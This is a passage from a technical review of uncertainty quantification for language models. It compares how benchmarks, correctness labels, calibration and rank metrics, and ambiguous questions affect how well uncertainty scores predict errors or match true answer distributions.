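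They argue that what counts as reducible uncertainty changes for agents. Uncertainty from an ambiguous question looks irreducible when a model must answer at once, but an agent can ask the user what they meant. Uncertainty from missing knowledge looks reducible until a search finds nothing. They want research instead on uncertainty from underspecified requests, follow-up questions that reduce it, and ways to explain it in words. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also calls for a new framework for interactive agents and notes that most research still studies single questions and answers.

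The title of one paper cited in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) defends the division: *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. González-García and colleagues give the practical reason that only epistemic uncertainty justifies collecting more data or improving the model. Even Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the traditional measures remain useful in some areas.

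On a middle view, the division is meaningful only relative to a stated analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to most observers but predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state. The measure by Wang and Holmes fits this view because it is defined relative to particular extra information. They note that this information can be clarifying questions and their answers instead of examples. Suppose an agent is asked for the capital of Georgia and gives Tbilisi and Atlanta a probability of 0.5 each. Looking up both places leaves the zero-one risk at 0.5, while asking whether the user means the country or the US state lowers it to 0. The reducible uncertainty is therefore 0 for the search and 0.5 for the question, whichever of the two labels is applied to it.

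## Evidence from predicting errors

The evidence for an uncertainty score is usually an experiment in which the score predicts errors, rather than a derivation or a set of axioms. Researchers ask a model questions with known answers, keep one answer per question and compute the score for each. A correctness function labels each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and an AUROC summarises how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

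Translations and summaries have degrees of quality, so an evaluator who wants an AUROC for them has to choose a cut-off. Vashurin and colleagues object that earlier papers chose it arbitrarily, and they use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead, as in the CoCoA experiments. It compares areas under the curve of average quality against the share of answers discarded:

PRR = (area for the score − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order).

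Suppose four answers, sorted from least to most uncertain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. Accuracy is 1/2 for all four, 2/3 after discarding the most uncertain one, 1/2 after discarding two and 1 after discarding three, an average of 0.67. A random order averages 0.50 and a perfect one 0.79, so the PRR is 0.57. The AUROC of the original order is 0.75. Both scores depend only on the order of the answers.

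### What two large comparisons found

Vashurin and colleagues built a benchmark called LM-Polygraph and used it to test more than two dozen scores. The tasks were trivia, questions about a conversation, multiple-choice exams, school mathematics, translation into English and news summaries. The table gives PRR by length of output, pooled over all tasks and two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B.

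| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| U_Deg with an entailment model | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

For very short outputs, sequence probability predicts errors at least as well as any other score in the table, and it needs only one generation. For long outputs, scores that compare several samples do better. Length may not be the cause of this difference, because the shortest outputs come mostly from multiple-choice exams and the longer ones from other tasks.

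P(True) was worse than discarding answers at random. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that their models were too small to judge their own answers. In their tests of models that return only text, including GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence was the best kind of score on multiple-choice exams but did poorly on trivia and questions about a conversation.

Another part of the benchmark tests the measures on single claims. Models wrote biographies of 100 famous people, and GPT-4 split the texts into claims and checked them. On Mistral's English biographies, claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.74 and sequence probability had 0.65. On Yi's Chinese biographies, the figures were only 0.61 and 0.51.

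Ou and colleagues published a second large comparison in June 2026, with trivia, school mathematics and 164 programming problems. When they averaged the ranks of the scores over seven metrics and four small models, the graph scores U_Deg and U_EigV came first. The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the AUROCs on trivia when the models answered without reasoning first:

| Model | Sequence probability | Perplexity | U_EigV | P(True) |
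|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 0.57 | – |

P(True) is the best of the four scores for the larger Qwen model but useless for both Llama models. U_EigV is the best for both Llamas and the worst for that Qwen model, so a developer who chose a score using results from one family would choose badly for the other.

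DeepSeek-V3 is by far the largest model in the table, and U_EigV did worst on it. Ou and colleagues nevertheless report that the scores performed better on DeepSeek-V3 than on the small models for trivia and mathematics. For trivia, this holds on two of their other ranking metrics, the areas under the precision–recall and accuracy–rejection curves. Both areas rise when a model is right more often, even if the score is no better at finding the errors.

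The two comparisons give very different results for eccentricity. LM-Polygraph ranks it among the three best scores for models that return only text, whereas Ou and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.26 and 0.37 for it on trivia with the small models. Reversing the sign of a score turns an AUROC of 0.26 into 0.74, so their version probably had the wrong sign.

### A fair ranking with a very large calibration error

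Ou and colleagues tested perplexity on TriviaQA with Qwen3 1.7B answering without reasoning first. They report an AUROC of 0.710, meaning that in about seven of ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher perplexity. However, the ECE was 73.9%, so the corresponding confidences differed from the accuracy by an average of about 74 percentage points. The Brier score was 0.69, while a constant 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

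Perplexity has no upper limit, so its ECE depends on how one converts it to a scale from 0 to 1.

The ECE also depends heavily on how often the model is right. On school mathematics, the ECE of perplexity for the same model was 92.4% when it answered directly and 5.3% when it reasoned first. Judging by the other metrics, its accuracy seems to have risen from 2% or 3% to about 70%. Confidences that were far too high for the direct answers happened to be close to the accuracy of the reasoned ones. AUROC also rose, from 0.39 to 0.64.

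Some of the calibration figures in this comparison must be wrong. A Brier score can never be lower than the square of the ECE for the same confidences. For Llama 3.2 1B on mathematics, U_EigV has an ECE of 0.381, whose square is 0.145, but a Brier score of 0.070. The figures for perplexity on TriviaQA are consistent with this limit, since the Brier score is not below the square of the ECE (0.739² = 0.55).

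### How the labels shape the result

The reliability of an AUROC depends on the accuracy of the labels used to compute it. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven correctness functions while holding the answers and uncertainty scores fixed. They used four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed with the correctness function.

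Several of these functions count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common. Recall is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference, precision is the same length divided by the length of the answer, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", recall is 1 and precision is 1/6, so F1 is 0.29. This is below a common threshold of 0.5, so the correct answer is marked wrong. Answering only "Canberra" would score 1.

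To find out which functions to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers from a Qwen model. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Correctness function | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
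| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore, a model trained to compare the facts in two texts | 0.82–0.87 |
| Prompted judge, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 |

The zero in the top row is partly due to the prompt, which asked for complete sentences, while the reference answers were short. AlignScore and the prompted judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. This agreement supports the LM-Polygraph results for question answering, which rely mainly on AlignScore.

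The word-counting functions and some uncertainty scores both favour short answers. In these experiments, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its probability was −0.9. The correlation between length and ROUGE-L F1 labels ranged from −0.5 to −0.7, while the correlation between length and the judge's labels was zero. Length alone was competitive with uncertainty scores at predicting errors when the word-counting functions labelled the answers, but it ranked last when the judge labelled them.

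For example, suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each group is right. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.50. If the correctness function wrongly marks 10 of the right long answers as wrong, the answers labelled right include 25 short and 15 long ones, and those labelled wrong include 25 short and 35 long ones. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.60, only because the score and the labelling errors both depend on length.

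### Random errors in the labels

Labelling errors that have nothing to do with the score do less harm. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share of those labelled wrong that really are wrong. The derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1).

If half the answers are right and the grader flips 10% of the labels at random, a and b are both 0.9. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74, and a competing score's true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.70. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04, so the order is more likely to come out wrong by chance in a small test. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in their main text, but their appendix correctly shows that it is biased toward 0.5 and that only the order of the scores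 is preserved.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a simpler formula, AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p for a flip rate p. It also yields 0.74 here, but it holds only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If 80% of the answers are right, the same flip rate puts many right answers into the smaller group labelled wrong, and the measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Measured AUROCs from an easy and a hard question set may therefore not be comparable, even with the same grader.

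Flip rates near 10% are realistic. Vashurin and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels for biography claims matched human labels for 98% of the English claims and 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. These labeling errors may not be random, however. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model helps to compute the score and to grade the answers, its mistakes can affect both. A judge's grades might also depend on the style in which a model expresses confidence.

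### Several judges, exact tests and Elo ratings

A prompted judge's verdict can change with a new sample, a reworded prompt or a different model. *Addressing Pitfalls* estimates that with one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between scores. The paper recommends computing an AUROC with each of several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduces it little further.

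The same paper also tested how much a researcher could improve a score's apparent performance by choosing the correctness function. It counted how often each score ranked among the top three in its question-answering experiments. Perplexity ranked there 12.5% of the time when correctness was averaged over several judges, and 44% of the time with the most favourable function. G-NLL rose from 37.5% to 69%. Plain answer length rose from 31% to 56%, so a researcher could present it as a leading uncertainty measure without falsifying any results.

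Some tasks need no judge because a program can run unit tests on code or check whether a text meets stated constraints. *Addressing Pitfalls* used one dataset of each kind. On the constrained texts, only the largest judges with an adapted prompt ranked the uncertainty scores in an order that correlated with the ranking from the exact check. A judge that looks for the same meaning as the reference is misled when a text satisfies every constraint but shares no content with the reference.

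The paper adds two tests that replace the correctness label, so no answers need grading. The first checks whether a score is higher on unanswerable or controversial questions. The second shuffles words in the passage that a question refers to and measures whether the score rises with the amount of shuffling. These tests don't directly measure whether a score predicts errors, since a model may answer correctly from a shuffled passage.

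To summarise so many experiments, the authors borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game that the score with the higher AUROC wins. If score A has a rating d points above score B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 91% for a lead of 400 points. The ratings can combine experiments that tested different sets of scores. They ignore the margin of victory, so an advantage of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.2, and they depend on which tasks the organisers include.

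No score was best on every task. Length normalisation lowered performance almost everywhere except in the shuffling test. G-NLL and EigenScore did well on longer code, though three of the paper's four authors had introduced G-NLL. Simple scores were often competitive outside question answering. All the scores did poorly on base models.

### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues proposed rank-calibration in 2024 as a test that needs neither a threshold for correctness nor a score on a probability scale. It asks only that average quality fall as uncertainty rises. Let r(u) be the average quality of answers with uncertainty u. The rank-calibration error is the average, over the answers, of

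|share of answers with r at least r(u) − share of answers with uncertainty at most u|.

Suppose a third of the answers have uncertainty 1, a third have 2 and a third have 3, with average qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The first group has the lowest uncertainty and the highest quality, so it adds no error. For the second group, two thirds of the answers have an uncertainty of at most 2, but all the answers are in groups with an average quality of at least 0.5, a difference of 1/3. The third group is also off by 1/3, so the average error is 0.22.

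Rank-calibration can reveal that a group of very certain answers is worse than a group of slightly less certain ones, which AUROC can hide by averaging over all answers. But if three groups, ordered from most to least certain, had qualities of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the rank-calibration error would be zero even though the score would hardly help in choosing between answers. Like AUROC, rank-calibration provides no evidence about a score's numerical values.

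### The clustering critique

A more basic complaint is that error prediction rewards scores for the wrong thing. *Position*, by Chen, Da and colleagues (ICML 2026), argues that mainstream scores are a form of unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy explicitly sorts sampled answers into groups. U_EigV does so implicitly, because spectral clustering, a standard grouping algorithm, uses the same eigenvalues to infer the number of groups. Clustering measures how tight and separate the groups are, but not which one is correct, so it misses errors that a model repeats.

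The argument is sound for these scores, but the problem comes from using only the model's own output, not from clustering. *Position* exempts perplexity, which involves no clustering, yet perplexity is also low when a model is nearly certain of a false answer. The paper acknowledges the broader cause when it extends its criticism to any method "without grounding in external truth". It also exempts classifiers trained on correctness labels, which do use outside information, and ensembles, whose members can still share a mistake.

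As further evidence that the scores are arbitrary, Chen and colleagues compared the questions that three of the scores ranked as most uncertain, using Qwen2.5 32B on QASC, a set of school science questions. The overlap between two selections is the number of questions in both divided by the number in either. If both selections are random and each contains a share q of the questions, the expected overlap is about q/(2 − q), which gives the bottom row.

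| Pair | Most uncertain 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and U_EigV | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| U_EigV and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random selections | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

An overlap of 0.080 means that the two selections share about 15% of their questions, and 0.224 means they share about 37%. Both are above the 10% expected by chance, but not by much. A user who sends the most uncertain tenth of questions to a reviewer would send mostly different questions depending on which score they used.

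Low overlap does not show that any of the scores is bad at finding errors. If a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, two scores could each select 100 wrong answers with no questions in common. Sampling noise also lowers the overlap, and the comparison does not include the overlap between two runs of the same score as a baseline. The overlaps are also evidence against the paper's thesis. If semantic entropy and U_EigV were two versions of one clustering procedure, one would expect them to agree with each other more than U_EigV agrees with P(True), but they do not.

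### Belief and truth

*Position* answers five objections to its view. The most important is that uncertainty measures belief, not truth. On this view, if training has given a model a strong false belief, an accurate measure of that belief should show high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction in theory. They reply that a measure that accurately reflects a false belief is useless as a safeguard, and that researchers already treat uncertainty as a guide to truth when they evaluate it with AUROC.

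The first half of the reply is right about safeguards. Someone deciding whether to act on a medical answer needs the chance that it is correct, and the entropy of the model's answers can't replace that. But the entropy can still correctly measure the answers' spread. The appeal to AUROC is weak because it only shows what researchers hope for, and *Position* itself criticises AUROC as a misleading test.

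Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate the high AUROCs reported in the literature, in reply to the objection that these AUROCs show consistency predicts correctness well enough. A calculation supports this. AUROC is an average over the wrong answers, so each kind of error counts in proportion to its frequency. If a score has an AUROC of 0.85 on 90% of the errors and 0.40 on the 10% that the model repeats consistently, its overall AUROC is still 0.81.

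Their proposed remedy would not solve this. They want evaluators to set a threshold that flags fewer than 0.1% of the right answers and to report the share of errors it catches. Such a threshold flags only the most uncertain answers, so it would always miss a confident error, which has lower uncertainty than most right answers. To measure the danger that concerns them, an evaluator could report the error rate among the most certain tenth of answers, or set the threshold to catch 99% of the errors and count how many right answers it flags.

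Some practitioners defend the scores' sensitivity to temperature and other settings as useful flexibility. *Position* replies that a good measure should be stable over a reasonable range of settings, and proposes averaging AUROC over temperatures from 0 to 1. Stability is a suitable requirement for a score meant to give the chance that a fixed answer is wrong, but not for an entropy, which should change with temperature. The average would also penalise sampling scores for their results at temperature 0, where no one would use them.

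The paper answers the objection that open-ended text has no single truth by noting that such text still contains claims that are true or false, such as a drug dose or a cited court case. This argument is convincing for factual writing, but not for choosing what to put in a summary. Chen and colleagues would require every score to pass a test on code or mathematics first. The results in *Addressing Pitfalls* suggest that passing would prove little about other tasks, since different scores did well on code and on question answering.

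The remaining objection is that larger models will solve the problem. *Position* replies that training on human preferences encourages an authoritative tone and pulls probabilities away from the truth. Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence against this objection. Among the models they tested, larger ones made about as many consistent errors as smaller ones.

### Does P(True) cluster anything?

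P(True) fits the clustering claim badly because, in its basic form, it is the probability of one next token, computed for a single answer, with no samples to compare or group. *Position* acknowledges that the mechanism differs and argues that P(True) instead divides the model's hidden states into regions of high and low confidence. Its evidence is a two-dimensional plot of hidden states, in which answers with high and low P(True) appear in separate areas.

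Some separation is what one would expect from the way a language model computes probabilities. If h is the final hidden state, the log-odds of "True" against "False" are

ln [P(True) / P(False)] = (w_True − w_False) · h + a constant,

where w_True and w_False are the model's weights for the two tokens. States with high and low log-odds therefore lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The same is true of a logistic regression trained on correctness labels, which *Position* holds up as the right approach. The plot cannot distinguish a score that tracks truth from one that does not.

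P(True) also need not follow consistency. A model may give the same wrong answer in every sample and still assign a low probability to "True" when asked about it. Whether it does so has to be tested, and results differ greatly between models, with AUROCs of 0.86 for Qwen3 4B and 0.49 for Llama 3.2 3B. The clustering description better fits the variant whose prompt also lists several sampled answers. A weaker version of the claim, that the calculation uses no outside facts, holds for every form of P(True).

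### What users would do with a score

*From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic et al., 2025) argues that research on uncertainty should start from the people who use it. It objects that the usual benchmarks are too unlike real tasks, and that the usual metrics may not show whether a score helps anyone decide. *Position* cites the paper to support its own case for usefulness.

The comparisons above illustrate the first complaint, because they consist largely of trivia, exams and school mathematics, where a short reference answer exists. People who need an uncertainty score usually have no reference answer and often ask for longer responses. The main models in the two large comparisons are all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and all but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini have at most 12 billion parameters.

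The criticism of metrics applies even when the benchmark is perfect. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and two scores rank them from most to least uncertain as follows.

| Score | Order, most uncertain first | AUROC | Errors among the first 10 | Errors among the first 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 wrong, 40 right, 10 wrong, 40 right | 0.75 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 right, 20 wrong, 60 right | 0.75 | 0 | 20 |

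An editor with time to check ten answers should use A, because they would find ten errors with A and none with B. If they can check 40, they should use B, because they would then find all 20 errors. A and B have equal AUROCs because AUROC averages over every possible number of checks, but an editor needs the result only for the number they can make.

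## Evidence from questions whose answer probabilities are known

Testing whether a model spreads its probability correctly over several valid answers requires a known answer distribution P, because labels of right or wrong don't contain this information. Tomov and colleagues estimated P for about 3,000 questions and compared uncertainty scores with the gap KL(P‖M), where M is the model's distribution over meanings. They also proved that entropy tends to track this gap when each question has one right answer, but need not otherwise.

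### Why entropy works when one answer is right

If y is the only right answer, P gives it all the probability and the gap reduces to

KL(P‖M) = −ln M(y | x).

The gap is small only if the model puts most of its probability on y. A model with high entropy hasn't put most of its probability on any one answer. Suppose a question has three possible answers and the model's entropy is at least 1 nat. Then no answer can have a probability above 0.55, so the gap is at least −ln 0.55 = 0.60 nats, whichever answer is right.

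This guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With 100 possible answers, a model can have an entropy of 1 nat and still give one answer a probability of 0.87, by spreading the remaining probability across the other 99. The gap could then be as small as 0.14 nats. Free text has no limit on the number of possible answers, so in principle the gap could be arbitrarily close to zero.

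A model can have low entropy and still be wrong, but the average gap limits how often this happens. If the entropy is below 0.325 nats, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9. The gap is then at most 0.11 nats if that answer is right and at least 2.30 nats if it is wrong. Suppose the average gap over all questions is 0.3 nats and 80% of the questions have entropy this low. The top answer can be wrong on at most 0.3 / (2.30 × 0.8) = 16% of these low-entropy questions, since more errors would push the average above 0.3.

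With an average gap of 1 nat, the limit rises to 54%, which is too high to be reassuring. Computing the average gap also requires the right answers. The bound therefore shows only that if a model is mostly right, its confident answers are mostly right too. It doesn't help with a model that repeats its mistakes, because that model's average gap is large.

### Why it fails when several answers are valid

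Suppose a model gives three answers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its semantic entropy is 1.03 nats and its zero-one risk is 0.50. Both follow from the model's probabilities alone, but the gap between those probabilities and the true ones also depends on what the true ones are.

| True probabilities | Gap in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 |
| One third each | 0.07 |
| Only the first answer is right | 0.69 |
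| Only the second answer is right | 1.20 |
| Only the third answer is right | 1.61 |

The model is perfect in the top row and badly wrong in the bottom row, but any score computed from its three probabilities is the same in both. Tomov and colleagues call this the non-identifiability of epistemic uncertainty, and the proof applies to any output. The gap is zero if the truth equals the output, but it is at least the logarithm of the number of answers if only the model's least probable answer is right, because that answer's probability cannot exceed an equal share. Ensembles have a similar weakness. If three models are each certain of a different answer, their mutual information is at its maximum, even though their average is exactly right when the three answers are equally valid.

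If we assume that each question has one right answer, only the last three rows of the table remain, and the gap in those rows is at least 0.69. Even then, we cannot use the score to tell a gap of 0.69 from one of 1.61, so it indicates the size of the gap only roughly.

The paper's appendix shows that the problem is not knowing how ambiguous a question is, rather than ambiguity itself. If every question had three equally valid answers, one could calculate the gap from the model's output. It would be 0.07 nats for the model above and 1.98 nats for one that gave 0.98 to a single answer and 0.01 to each of the others. Low entropy would then indicate a large gap.

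The result covers only scores computed from M, so it does not apply to P(True), iterative prompting or hidden-state classifiers, which use other information. It is also a worst-case result, so entropy could still correlate with the gap on the questions that people actually ask. Checking this requires an experiment in addition to the proof.

### Estimating answer probabilities from Wikipedia

The experiment used two older collections of questions. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) introduced questions that call for several answers, such as the names of the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. AmbigQA consists of real search queries, many with more than one reading. Tomov and colleagues added answer probabilities to both and named the results MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*.

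GPT-4.1 mini reworded each question to ask for a single answer, for example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and picked a keyword. The researchers divided English Wikipedia into 65 million passages and searched for those containing both the keyword and a valid answer. Gemma 3 12B then checked whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.28. They dropped questions if any valid answer had no passages. This left 468 questions in MAQA\*, with an average entropy of 1.11 nats, and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*, with an average of 0.64.

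To estimate M, they sampled 30 answers per question at each model's default settings and grouped them by meaning. They assigned a probability of 0.01 to any valid answer that never came up, and this choice strongly affects the size of the gap. In an example from the paper, the probabilities under P are 0.30 for heat, 0.34 for fuel and 0.36 for oxygen, while the model's are 0.4 for heat, 0.4 for oxygen and 0.2 for carbon. The gap is 1.07 nats, all of it due to the missing answer, fuel. With 0.001 instead of 0.01, the gap would have been 1.86 nats.

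They therefore had good reason to report rankings rather than sizes. They used concordance, the probability that the question with the higher uncertainty score in a pair also has the larger gap. Like AUROC, concordance is 0.5 for random scores, but it doesn't require sorting answers into right and wrong.

The test covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. TriviaQA, which has one right answer per question, was used for comparison. The table shows results for the base version of Gemma, except for the ensemble, which combines all three base models.

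| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR, which weights tokens and samples by relevance | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
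| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The other models show the same drop. Across all six, the concordance of semantic entropy ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, from 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\*, and from 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. The paper describes performance on ambiguous questions as close to random, which fits MAQA\*, but a concordance of 0.66 on AmbigQA\* is modestly better than random, probably because many of its questions have one dominant answer. Iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several answers, did little better than semantic entropy.

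The low results for hidden states are weaker evidence. These predictors were trained on the gap itself with three-fold cross-validation, so on MAQA\* each one learned from only about 312 questions. A larger training set might reveal information that they missed.

Within the two ambiguous sets, concordance fell as the entropy of P rose, and for the most ambiguous questions the concordance of several scores dropped below 0.5, as expected from the calculation with three equally valid answers. Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. The table gives the concordance of semantic entropy for four sizes of Gemma 3.

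| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

A small model often gives none of the valid answers, and its answers vary widely, so high entropy still indicates a large gap. A large model gives more of the valid answers, and its entropy depends more on the question itself. Someone who tested semantic entropy only on trivia would conclude that it works better on larger models.

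### Text frequency as a stand-in for truth

These results depend on whether the share of Wikipedia passages is a reasonable P. The main argument for it is that a base model learns to predict text, so an ideal one would reproduce the frequencies of its training data. Models also had smaller gaps on facts that Wikipedia mentions more often. Tomov and colleagues repeated the counts with two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and found similar distributions. The concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA\* was 0.55 and 0.53, respectively.

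But the number of passages that mention a fact is not the probability that it answers a question. People may write about oxygen in the fire triangle for many reasons, none of which makes oxygen a better answer than fuel. The paper's opening example asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Metformin may well appear in more passages than its alternatives, but a patient needs to know which drug suits them, and text frequency doesn't measure that. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited data.

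The annotators of the original collections decided which answers are valid, and Wikipedia determines only how P divides the probability among them. A false answer therefore gets zero probability however often it appears in print. This makes P more useful as a guide to truth, but it weakens the argument that an ideal predictor of text would match P.

The list of valid answers can be incomplete too. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) reports that AmbigQA's annotations often omit answers or contain errors, and it uses a corrected set of 100 questions for its own tests. One example asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson in 2016. If the annotation listed only Holloway, a model that gave each actor a probability of 0.5 would have a gap of 0.69 nats even though both answers are correct.

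Errors in P push the concordance of every score, even a perfect one, toward 0.5. The researchers tested for this by allowing for uncertainty in the counts. With the largest allowance, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA\* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA\*. They interpreted this as confirming their result, but a vaguer reference would also make a good score look worse. The experiment includes no score known to be good, so it cannot show how much of the drop from 0.91 comes from the reference.

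A large gap need not matter to a user, either. When asked to name one component of the fire triangle, a model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, yet its gap from the Wikipedia distribution is about 2.2 nats. Instruction-tuned models behaved similarly, with entropy close to zero for most questions and much larger average gaps than base models. Tomov and colleagues call this undesirable. It is if M should represent all the valid answers, but it doesn't harm a user who only wants one component of the fire triangle.

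### Tests that vary the source of uncertainty

Other studies keep the usual target, whether an answer is right, but vary the type of question. *Why Don't You Know?* has 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another has several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and any of them counts as right. The third lacks the context needed to answer it, so the model has to ask for clarification, and any direct answer counts as wrong. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked every one.

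The researchers applied 16 scores to five models. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), averaged over the models. The last column is for a mix of single-answer questions and questions that lack context.

| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
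| U_EigV | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The scores' performance fell by similar amounts in the last two columns, but for opposite reasons. Having several valid answers raises the scores of right answers. If a question has four equally valid answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.25, every right answer has a negative log-probability of 1.39 and looks like a guess. When context was missing, the models almost never requested it. They answered consistently under one reading of the question, so their scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

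The averages hide some exceptions. For two of the five models, some of the 16 scores (4 for one model and 7 for the other) did slightly better with several valid answers than with one. Stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but dropped sharply for Llama 3.3 70B.

A PRR of 0.43 is far from random, but it is compatible with the results on MAQA\* because PRR measures how well a score finds errors, not how well it tracks the gap from P. A model that always answers "oxygen" has a large gap from P but makes no errors, so a low score for it is misleading about the gap but correct about errors. Entropy can also still help find errors, because a model that knows none of the valid answers may scatter its guesses more widely than one that knows several.

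In the original MAQA test, having several valid answers weakened the uncertainty score even less. Yang and colleagues measured how often five sampled responses agreed. On questions about world knowledge, this score had an average AUROC of 0.81 with one right answer and 0.79 with several. But they asked for all the answers at once. A model that knows all three judges should give the same three names every time, so the complete list is in effect a single right answer. If the question asks for just one judge, the samples can differ and all be correct.

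The studies also differ in how they treat underspecified questions. Yang and colleagues found that, for Llama 3 8B, agreement had almost the same AUROC on AmbigQA questions with one answer (0.823) as on those with several (0.825). They explain that the model picks one reading of a question and answers it. *Why Don't You Know?* reports the same behaviour but marks the answer wrong because the model should have asked for clarification. Whether low uncertainty is a failure here depends on what the user would have wanted.

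Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that error rates rise steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but only slightly on ambiguous ones. They then trained small networks to predict errors from an uncertainty score and information about ambiguity. The table gives the PRR of semantic entropy for Qwen3 14B, using the design with separate networks for ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

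| Information about ambiguity | AmbigQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Dataset's labels | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Predicted by a classifier | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The predicted labels helped more than the dataset's labels, so ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation. The classifier takes other uncertainty scores as input, and its predictions probably carry some of their information about errors. The results for iterative prompting on TriviaQA support this, since its PRR rose from 0.20 to 0.57 with predicted labels but stayed at 0.20 with the dataset's labels. The gain of 0.03 to 0.05 from the dataset's labels is a better estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity improves semantic entropy.

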